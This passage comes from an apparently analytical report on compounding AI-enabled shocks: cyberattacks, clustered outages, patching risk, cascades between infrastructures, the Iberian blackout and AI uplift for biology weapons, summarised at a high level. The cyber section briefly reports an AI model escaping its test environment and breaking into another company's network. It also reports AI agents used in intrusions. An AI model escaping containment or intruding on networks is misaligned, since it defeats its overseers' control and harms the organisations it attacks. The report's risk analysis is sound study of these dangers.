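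The NCSC also said that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and that the AI tools are, for now, noisy and so easy to detect. This suggests that AI has so far made familiar attacks quicker and cheaper, without making the average one more destructive.

In a few incidents the use of AI is documented or at least specifically reported:

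- In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device central to a series of attacks on American water systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil water as a precaution.
- In October 2026, intruders broke into the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, a set of AI agents that its makers designed for security testing.
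- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists it alongside a case from July 2026 in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's network. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with AI security work to sell.

In other cases, the use of AI is presumed or unproven. A British power plant shut down for four days in August 2026 after a break-in that The Telegraph blamed on Iran-backed hackers, though the shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. One security specialist told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American water attacks, but that is a weak basis for concluding that AI helped at the plant. In May 2025 ransomware disabled the electronic records of Kettering Health, an Ohio hospital network, for about two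 weeks, and a few months later an attack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. There is no public evidence that AI played an important part in either attack.

So none of the most disruptive attacks has documented AI use, and those that do have it caused fairly little disruption. This record gives premise 1 only modest support, though AI may have contributed more than it shows, because investigators often can't tell who or what wrote an attacker's code.

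Officials expect cyber incidents to get much worse. In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. The agency probably sees more incidents than anyone else in the country, but it was also calling for urgent investment in cyber resilience when it made these forecasts. The Five Eyes warning in June was some months ahead of the evidence.

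### The outages of November 2026

Several shocks can arrive together without an attacker. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, the United States had outages so close together that many people suspected a common cause.

Microsoft's email service failed on the morning of Thursday 12 November, along with parts of Teams and other Microsoft 365 products. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) puts the email interruption at almost 24 hours. Millward's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that on Friday evening, more than 30 hours after the start, Microsoft was still working through delayed messages and had not declared the problem solved. In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the failure to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that route email. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and American demand was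 at its peak. Microsoft can normally handle all three conditions at once, but the defect caused the servers to stop responding.

On Friday afternoon, while Microsoft was still recovering, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Excess data traffic had disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* traces the traffic to two sites, including one where a contractor had been installing a new router. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The FAA blamed its ageing network, while CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* cites sources who said a network update had set off the crash. The FAA had not determined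 a root cause when it issued its statement.

Chase bank also had trouble with its online services around the same time. On Tuesday 17 November, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, began to fail intermittently. The agency staggered its employees' arrival because the morning rush of logins put the most strain on the network. By Friday it was mostly back to normal, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*.

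Officials denied that a cyberattack had caused the air-traffic or NSA failures, and said the NSA failure was unrelated to the others. The outages could plausibly have coincided by chance. If outages this prominent happen independently about once a fortnight, four should fall within five days of each other roughly once in seven years. If they happen weekly, such a cluster should occur once or twice a year. People also pick out these clusters afterwards. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), for example, grouped the outages with an overturned cruise ship and a bomb near an ethanol plant.

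A more specific suspicion is that engineers caused the outages by rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. The NSA outage fits this best. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after patches to PHP, a common programming language. But the NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance", and one insider said that the network had been unstable for weeks. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, noted that it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw. At Microsoft the defect was months old and the maintenance was planned, and nothing published about the FAA's router ties it to a security patch. The suspicion may be right about one of the four outages, but there is no good evidence that it explains the cluster.

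### When defence causes the outage

Even so, in at least three of the four cases, the trouble began while engineers were changing something. AI is increasing the number of changes they have to make. Horne said that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month.

Each patch carries a small risk of breaking the system it protects. If one in 10,000 caused a serious outage, an organisation that installed 1,000 patches a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of such an outage that year, and one that installed 10,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance. The real rates are unknown and vary enormously, but more patching without better testing must mean more outages. A supplier that sends the same faulty patch to thousands of customers causes a common-cause failure, as CrowdStrike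 did in 2024.

Testing each patch for longer would help, but it leaves the flaw open in the meantime. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy contends that AI can exploit a flaw within 15 minutes. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in alarming utilities, but if attackers need only hours, two weeks of testing is risky. The choice is harder for a water company, because it can't easily switch off its equipment to install a patch.

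Defenders also stop services on purpose. Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems to contain the attack in 2025, and the FAA grounded flights because its controllers had lost some of their radar and radio. Such decisions accept a definite disruption to avoid a possible disaster, which is usually sensible. But a false alarm can also prompt a shutdown and cause a shock, and AI that finds more flaws and suspicious activity will probably raise more false alarms.

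Outages from patching are easier to limit than attacks, because a supplier can send an update to a few machines first and withdraw it if it causes problems. AI may also help to write and test better patches.

### How long recovery takes

A common objection to this claim is that cyber damage is brief and reversible. Microsoft's outage supports the objection, since email returned within about a day and, according to Office Watch, no messages were lost. Recovery has taken longer in larger cases, but most of the lost function still returned within weeks.

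In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread worldwide, wiping the computers it reached. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt some 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. The attack in February 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, halted the company's operations. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported that the attack cost about $3.1 billion that year. The CrowdStrike failure crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost more than 5,000 organisations a total of £1.9 billion.

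| Shock | First large recovery | Fuller recovery | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | 10 days (Maersk's computers) | months at some companies | $10 billion worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | 2 weeks (pharmacy claims) | about 9 months | $3.1 billion to its owner |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 6 days (97 per cent of computers) | about 10 days | $5.4 billion to large US companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 5 weeks (production restarts) | about 11 weeks | £1.9 billion to the UK |

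The costs aren't strictly comparable, because each estimate covers different people's losses. The recovery times are more useful, since they show how frequent shocks would have to be to cause lasting harm. The model hospital, which took a year to repair half its damage, needed about 14 months between 10-point shocks. That interval shrinks in proportion to the repair time, so a hospital that repairs half its damage in a month can survive such shocks indefinitely if they come more than about five weeks apart. Pushing it over the threshold would take more than ten shocks a year, far more than any organisation in the table suffered. Ordinary cyber recovery is therefore fast enough to make premise 1 hard to satisfy for a single institution. The premise is easier to satisfy for insurers, repair firms and national agencies, which have to deal with attacks on many institutions.

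The objection is weaker when restoring a backup can't undo the harm. Change Healthcare could rebuild its computers but couldn't take back the stolen medical and personal data of about 190 million people. In June 2024 ransomware stopped blood testing at several London hospitals, which postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later named a long wait for a blood test result as a contributing factor in a patient's death. An attack that wrecks large transformers could leave a power company waiting a year or more for replacements.

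Victims of a cyberattack can also run out of money before their systems are restored. St Margaret's Health, a small hospital group in Illinois, couldn't bill insurers for months after a ransomware attack in 2021, and it named the attack among its reasons for closing in 2023. This is the kind of hysteresis premise 5 depends on, though the group had other financial troubles and might have closed anyway. After the Change Healthcare attack, UnitedHealth lent medical providers about $9 billion to keep them operating. Without financial support from a rich company or a government, many small practices could have gone out of business during a nine-month recovery.

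### Shocks timed to fall during recovery

Attackers, unlike storms, can choose to strike when an institution is already weak. The model hospital crossed its threshold only at the seventeenth shock when shocks came yearly, but it crosses at the sixth if an attacker delivers the same shocks a month apart. Someone able to launch six attacks could therefore do more lasting damage by launching them within half a year than by spreading them over a decade.

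Attackers already pay attention to timing. In 2021 criminals struck customers of the software company Kaseya just before the 4 July weekend, when few technicians were at work. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and tried to slow the recovery by jamming the electricity companies' telephone lines and disabling equipment that operators would have used to restore the supply. Workers switched the power back on by hand at the substations within hours, but the control centres still weren't fully working two months later.

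AI could make this easier. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". An AI agent that had mapped a network undetected could wait until the victim was in difficulty. The attacker doesn't have to cause the first shock, either. Anyone with an attack ready on 13 November could have launched it while flights were grounded and Microsoft was still restoring email, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

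However, a flaw held in reserve becomes useless once someone else finds and patches it, and AI is making that happen sooner. This should discourage attackers from saving up attacks for years, but it may also encourage them to use several at once before the flaws are patched. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want. Most criminals want a victim who can still pay, while a government at war might prefer one that is already crippled, so deliberate timing is a greater danger in an international conflict than in ordinary crime.

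## How a failure spreads from one infrastructure to another

An attack elsewhere can stop a hospital from functioning by cutting off its electricity, water or telephones. Premise 2 is that shocks often spread in this way. The evidence comes mostly from storms, earthquakes and ordinary breakdowns, and the recorded cascades are much milder than some well-known models predict.

### Four kinds of connection

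*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorted the connections between infrastructures into four kinds. *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2014) compared this scheme with several others. Only this scheme could classify all ten knock-on effects that the review gathered from real disasters.

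- A physical connection carries energy or materials. Water pumps stop in a power cut.
- A cyber connection carries information. When communications fail, the staff who run a power grid can no longer see or control parts of it.
- A geographic connection exists when two systems share a place. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, burst water mains flooded rail tunnels and a vault full of telephone cables.
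- A logical connection works by any other route, usually through people's decisions. When some metro stations close, passengers crowd onto the buses.

Each of these can run in one direction only. In an interdependence, it runs in both.

The distinction matters for AI-enabled shocks because cyberattacks, unlike earthquakes, rarely spread through geographic connections. Disinformation spreads mainly through logical connections. A false report of a fuel shortage can empty petrol stations while every refinery and pipeline is working normally. Petit and Lewis write in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that analysts rarely include such connections in their assessments, so the usual models probably underestimate how far a disinformation shock can spread.

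Besides cascades and common-cause failures, Rinaldi and colleagues described escalating failures. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) defines an escalating failure as one in which a disruption in one infrastructure makes an independent disruption in another more severe or slower to repair. Suppose a storm brings down power lines a week after ransomware disables the telephone company. The ransomware didn't cause the power cut, but repair crews who can't phone each other will take longer to restore power.

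### The arithmetic of two linked systems

The simplest way to estimate how far damage spreads comes from economics. The economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model describes how much each industry needs from every other. Haimes and Jiang adapted it to calculate "inoperability", the share of its normal work that a system can't do, which is the same thing as its deficit. Their equation is

q = Aq + c

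Here c is the direct damage to each system, q is the total deficit after knock-on effects have settled, and A holds the strength of each link, which is the fraction of one system's deficit that passes to another.

Suppose an attack directly removes 10 per cent of a region's electricity. Telecoms lose 0.6 of whatever share electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.2 of whatever share telecoms lose:

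electricity = 10 + 0.2 × telecoms

telecoms = 0.6 × electricity

At first telecoms lose 6 points. That reduces electricity by another 1.2 points, which reduces telecoms by a further 0.72, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Electricity ends 11.4 per cent down and telecoms 6.8 per cent down, so the feedback has added only 1.4 points to the original power cut.

If both links are 0.8, the same attack cuts electricity by 27.8 per cent and telecoms by 22.2 per cent. In general, the feedback multiplies the direct damage by 1/(1 − ab), where a and b are the two links. If both links are 0.95, the multiplier is about 10, and a 10 per cent attack shuts down the whole region.

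The multiplier is large only if both links are strong, and often only one is. According to a survey of businesses in the Tōkai region of Japan, which Ouyang cites, manufacturers would produce almost nothing if they lost only electricity, so the strength of the link from electricity to factories is close to 1. But a power station can run for a long time without most of the factories it supplies, so little of the damage spreads back to the power supply.

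The model's links usually come from records of what industries buy from each other in normal times. Ouyang warns that the results become unreliable when a shock is large or when it hits sectors that have not recovered from an earlier one, which limits the model's use for studying compounding shocks. The model also ignores how people adapt. In one estimate for a terrorist attack on the Los Angeles power system, the economic loss was $20.5 billion if businesses did not adjust, but $2.8 billion if they saved electricity, ran their own generators and made up lost production later. Both figures come from a model, but the large difference suggests that fixed links can badly exaggerate the spread of damage.

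### Why coupled networks can collapse suddenly

The best-known theory of cascades between infrastructures predicts a more dramatic effect than a multiplier. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2009) models two networks, such as power stations and the servers that control them, in which every node depends on a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group of working nodes in its own network.

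The failure then goes back and forth:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Other stations lose their path to the main cluster, and they fail too.
3. Every server whose station has failed goes down, which leaves more servers without a path to their own main cluster.
4. The stations that depended on those servers shut down, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

For n such networks with random connections, Ouyang reports an equation for the share of nodes that still work at the end:

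S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))^n

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k is the average number of connections per node. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as p is above 1/k. For two fully coupled networks, p must be above about 2.46/k. If k is 4, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before the main cluster disappears, but a coupled pair can lose only about 39 per cent.

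*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that the main cluster of a coupled pair of networks vanishes abruptly, while that of an isolated network shrinks to nothing gradually. The table shows how much of the first network still works for k = 4, including a case in which only half of the nodes in each network depend on a partner.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Single network | Half the nodes coupled | All the nodes coupled |
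|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 63% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 53% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 52% | none |

When the initial failure rises from 38 to 39 per cent of power stations, the fully coupled pair goes from partly working to complete failure. Premise 5 requires this kind of threshold, but few moderate shocks would disable more than a third of a country's power stations at once. After a 10 per cent failure, the network loses only 3 percentage points more when fully coupled than it would alone.

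The abrupt collapse also requires strict one-to-one dependence between nodes. When only half the nodes are coupled, the collapse is no longer abrupt, and the network keeps a main cluster until about 72 per cent of its nodes have failed, almost as many as in a network with no coupling. Partial dependence is common in real systems, where telephone masts have batteries, hospitals have generators, and staff can operate many substations by hand.

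*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) points out that the connections in real power grids and communication networks aren't random, but this doesn't always make the networks safer. A few very well-connected nodes help a single network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that such nodes make coupled networks more vulnerable to these failures, probably because a major hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that fails easily.

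Another problem is that when a power line fails, its current moves to parallel lines, which may then overload, so the failure doesn't spread from neighbour to neighbour. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) compares simple network models with simulations closer to how grids behave. It finds that connecting power and communication networks can make both safer, because communications let operators see a cascade and stop it. Coupling helps if power stations keep running when their control links fail, but does harm if they shut down.

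### What incident records show

Ouyang describes an analysis of 1,749 incidents in 29 European countries, taken from a database of failures that Eric Luiijf and colleagues built from news reports. The cascades did not go deep, whereas the records should contain some long chains if cascades between infrastructures were as severe as the fully coupled model predicts. The cascades also involved only a few kinds of infrastructure, and just two cases showed systems that had each harmed the other.

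Later work used a larger version of the database. By June 2009, the database covered more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide, according to *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010). *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare, and that most started in energy or telecommunications, ran in one direction and stopped quickly. Stergiopoulos and colleagues add that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps from the source.

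Failures rarely spread through many steps, partly because the probabilities multiply along the chain. If each failure has an even chance of causing the next, the chain continues for five steps only about 3 per cent of the time. Power and telecoms failures can still do a lot of damage in one step, because so many services use them directly.

In a typical case, a pipe burst at a major telecommunications site in Rome in 2004 and flooding knocked out the main power supply. The water also stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport had to close check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the local electricity distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely. All of these services depended directly on the site. The distributor's loss of control could have started a second round of failures, but Stergiopoulos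 and colleagues list no blackout among the effects.

Most infrastructure disruptions reported after the World Trade Center attack, a far larger shock than those considered here, did not involve links between systems. In *Managing Disruptions to Critical Interdependent Infrastructures*, Wallace, Mendonça and colleagues searched three months of *New York Times* reports after the attack and counted 155 disruptions with no link to another infrastructure and 51 cases with one. In 30 of the 51, the link was that the systems were in the same place, and a cyberattack would have produced few of those cases.

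Records based on news reports can miss technical links in a cascade, because journalists may report that the trains have stopped without learning that a timing signal failed first. Ouyang notes that it is unclear whether the recorded cascades stayed shallow because operators managed them well, because the links were weak, or because the deeper links were too technical to make the news. The first explanation would be the least reassuring, because good management uses staff and spare capacity that a run of shocks could exhaust.

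Still, the records support a weak version of premise 2. Shocks to power and telecoms often disrupt other services, but the disruption seldom spreads from one service to the next until a whole country stops functioning.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity in Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the failure to a rapid rise in voltage.

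Shortly before the blackout, the grid had been oscillating. Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this reduced the flow on some power lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. Devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage, but engineers had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff didn't have time to switch on the rest by hand. Many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that didn't respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required.

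Then power plants began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants in Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

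As plants disconnected, they stopped helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose and forced other plants to disconnect. Automatic defences cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Engineers had not designed those defences for excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

The three disconnections in the table add up to 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. In the network model, an 8 per cent failure would have caused only minor disruption. The model therefore underestimates how severe a cascade within a grid can be, although it overestimates how easily cascades pass between different infrastructures.

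Trains stopped across Spain and Portugal, and passengers had to walk out of metro tunnels. Traffic lights and card terminals failed. Mobile phone service worsened during the afternoon as the batteries at the masts ran down, while hospitals kept running on generators. The services that failed did so mostly because they had lost power, and most came back soon after it returned. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records brief disruption in a small area of south-west France and no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe.

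Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Spain used its links to France and Morocco to restart its grid, which sped up the repair.

The April 2025 blackout was too short to count as a moderate shock, and its effects might have spread much further if it had lasted a week. Backup batteries last for hours, and generators run only as long as someone delivers fuel. Those deliveries need drivers, working pumps and a way to pay, so a long power cut can create dependencies between infrastructures that don't matter in a short one. An attack that destroyed large transformers would test those dependencies more severely than the April 2025 blackout did.

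### AI suppliers as a shared weakness

Luiijf's database covers a period before most organisations moved their computing to the cloud. A modern hospital may rely as heavily on a cloud company as on its electricity supplier, and increasingly on an AI model hosted by that company. Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* lists products that several sectors buy from the same supplier as a possible source of common-cause failure.

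Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier is out of action one day in a hundred. If the outages are independent, one hospital is down every ten days on average, and all ten will practically never be down together. If they all switch to a single supplier with the same record, the average number of lost hospital days stays the same, but all ten go down together three or four days a year, and none can take the others' patients.

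A large supplier might be more reliable. If it fails only one day in a thousand, the hospitals lose a tenth as many days as before, but they still all fail together about once every three years. In the model with weakening recovery, rare large shocks did more lasting harm than frequent small ones with the same total damage. Concentration therefore has to cut total damage substantially before it makes the hospitals safer.

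Hospitals could avoid the cloud outage by running their own copies of a model. But the copies would share the same flaws, so an attacker who found an input that misled one could probably mislead them all. To protect against both dangers, hospitals would need different models as well as different computers, which would cost more.

AI can also create a new feedback loop. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, observe that power grids, transport and communications are coming to depend on AI, which needs electricity, water and telecommunications. In the input-output model, this strengthens the links in both directions, and the multiplier depends on the product of their strengths. If AI and electricity each passed 0.2 of their deficit to the other, a 10 per cent power cut would grow to 10.4 per cent. At 0.7 each, it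 would grow to 19.6 per cent.

How strong the links become depends largely on whether people can still take over when systems fail. In Ukraine in 2015, workers restored electricity by hand after hackers had disabled the controls. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. In their example, a faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a water utility might let the pipes run dry. The water failure is hypothetical, but their concern about concentration has firmer support because several large cloud outages have already occurred.

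AI systems from different companies could also fail together by reacting to each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios for a power grid, including one in which AI trading agents follow the same signals and destabilize the market. The Iberian investigation found that when certain generators changed their output quickly, the voltage changed quickly too, which gives this worry some physical support. If many AI traders told such plants to cut production in the same minute, they could disturb the grid even if none of them malfunctioned or broke a rule.

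However, the operators in Spain were too slow to switch on their reactors by hand. Faster automatic control, which needn't involve AI, might have prevented the blackout. A utility can automate the tasks that have to happen in seconds and still keep enough trained people to restart the system when the automation fails.

### Whether coupling slows repair

Coupling can delay recovery as well as spread damage. In Ouyang's example, a power cut interrupts mobile phone service, which makes it harder to coordinate repairs to the power network. The delay can be long even when the original cascade was small.

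Some later versions of the inoperability model include recovery over time. If both systems have the same repair rate k, and nothing new goes wrong, the equation is

dq/dt = k(Aq − q)

Suppose electricity and telecoms would each repair half of their deficit in a month if the other were working normally. With links of 0.6 and 0.2, halving the deficit takes about a month and a half. With both links at 0.8, it takes about five months once the initial adjustment is over, because neither system can recover far ahead of the other. In this example, strong coupling multiplies the damage by 2.8 but makes repair take about five times as long.

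When repair is slower, shocks can be further apart and still do lasting harm. The model hospital that repaired half of its damage in a month needed about five weeks between 10-point shocks to avoid lasting harm. If coupling stretched that month to five months, it would need almost six months between shocks. Ten attacks a year on one organisation is hard to imagine, but a region's linked services could plausibly suffer two or three shocks a year.

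After the World Trade Center attack, knock-on problems in transport and power were concentrated in the first week, according to Ouyang, while those in banking, government and emergency services increased as the restoration went on. This is only one disaster, and an unusual one, but it fits the idea that the organisations people rely on for recovery can keep disrupting each other after the pipes and cables are working again.

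Coupling helps a failed system recover when the other system is healthy, as when Spain drew on its neighbours' electricity. Operators usually repair power and communications first, which lets many other services resume at once. This order works well as long as most cascades begin in those two sectors and spread to others.

For most moderate shocks, then, coupling disrupts services connected to the one that failed first, but rarely brings down a country. The delay it causes to repairs is harder to measure but better supports the claim about compounding shocks, because it can occur whenever two linked systems are damaged in the same period, whatever the cause. The delay is likely to be longest when the shocks hit things that repairers use, such as telephones, payments to contractors or, increasingly, the AI service that helps them find the fault.

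## Engineered outbreaks and the capacity of health systems

Hospitals usually restore most of their computers within weeks of a cyberattack, because technicians can rebuild them from backups. An outbreak does much of its damage to people, including the nurses and doctors needed for the recovery. Outbreaks are rarer than cyberattacks, so they matter less for premise 1, but they may slow recovery more.

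This section covers an outbreak that health authorities contain within a country or region after some months, with at most about a thousand deaths. It could begin with an attack or with an accident in a laboratory where someone was altering a pathogen. Nearly all the evidence about how outbreaks affect hospitals comes from natural diseases. An engineered outbreak could be worse if existing vaccines didn't work against the pathogen, or if an attacker released it in several cities at once.

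### Help with knowledge and help in the laboratory

Making a dangerous pathogen takes knowledge, materials and hands-on skill. So far, controlled studies have found that AI helps beginners much more with the knowledge.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants with AI models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. That comparison favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so people better at using the models might have gained more.

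The advantage AI gave novices nearly disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

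So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

Sceptics argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most would-be attackers, whatever a chatbot tells them. The trial supports this view more strongly than its headline result suggests. About 94 per cent of the participants failed even though the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

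But the trial used models from mid-2025, and trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsettled debate about whether AI mainly enables beginners or makes trained people more efficient. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and already know how to handle the equipment. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported in September that several scientists and state-backed groups had used Anthropic's model for potentially dangerous research, though nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to AI.

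### What the laboratories conclude about their own models

AI companies publish "system cards" that describe the tests they run before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. This is partly a precaution, since Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell whether a model has this ability. The company judges that the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Biology experts gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. The model also made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors more often than those who didn't.

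Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reaches the same judgement. In June the company had been less sure about an earlier model, Mythos 5. It called its decision on that model "much less clear" than before and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Tests of Mythos 5.2 in November showed the same mixture of speed and poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR have asked Anthropic for new tests, more trials with human participants and independent risk assessments, which is reasonable because the company sells the models it is judging.

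Safeguards limit who can use these abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its latest model has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for fuller access. These controls don't apply to people who download other models. Specialised biology software is even less restricted. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

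Even a large rise in risk would leave engineered outbreaks infrequent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If a country now expects one such outbreak every fifty years, a doubling would bring one every twenty-five years, and a tenfold rise one every five. Engineered outbreaks alone are therefore unlikely to come faster than health systems can recover. They are more likely to matter as one shock that takes a long time to recover from, among many that take less.

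### How the backlog outlives the outbreak

Patients with the new disease fill the wards, and some staff fall ill or go into quarantine. Managers cancel planned operations to free beds and nurses. When the last infected patient goes home, the people whose operations were cancelled are still waiting, and some exhausted staff resign.

The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto was a moderate shock in the sense used here, but it disrupted care across the city. The disease infected about 375 people in Ontario, more than a hundred of them health workers, and killed 44. The province ordered hospitals in the area to stop non-urgent work. Michael Schull and colleagues later found that planned surgical admissions in Toronto had fallen by about a fifth.

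The time needed to clear a backlog depends on how much spare capacity is left afterwards:

time to clear = operations lost / spare operations per week

Suppose a hospital group normally performs 1,000 operations a week, and an outbreak cuts that to 600 for 20 weeks. The group falls 8,000 operations behind. If 1,000 new patients still join the list each week and staff later manage 1,050 operations a week, the backlog shrinks by 50 a week and takes 160 weeks, or about three years, to clear. If a cyberattack then limits the group to 400 operations a week for five weeks, the backlog grows by 3,000 and takes another 60 weeks to clear.

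By the definition of function used so far, the group has fully recovered once it performs 1,000 operations a week again, even though the backlog has not begun to shrink. If enough nurses leave to keep the group at 980 operations a week, only 2 per cent below full capacity, the backlog grows by 20 a week indefinitely. In practice, some patients get better, die or pay for treatment elsewhere, and governments can hire staff, so real backlogs don't grow forever.

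Outbreaks and cyberattacks both leave backlogs, but outbreaks are more likely to harm the staff who have to clear them. The nurses who work through an outbreak will also have to keep records on paper if ransomware strikes the following year.

### Ebola in West Africa

Between 2014 and 2016, Ebola infected more than 28,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killed about 11,300. The epidemic was much larger than a moderate shock, and it struck countries with very few doctors.

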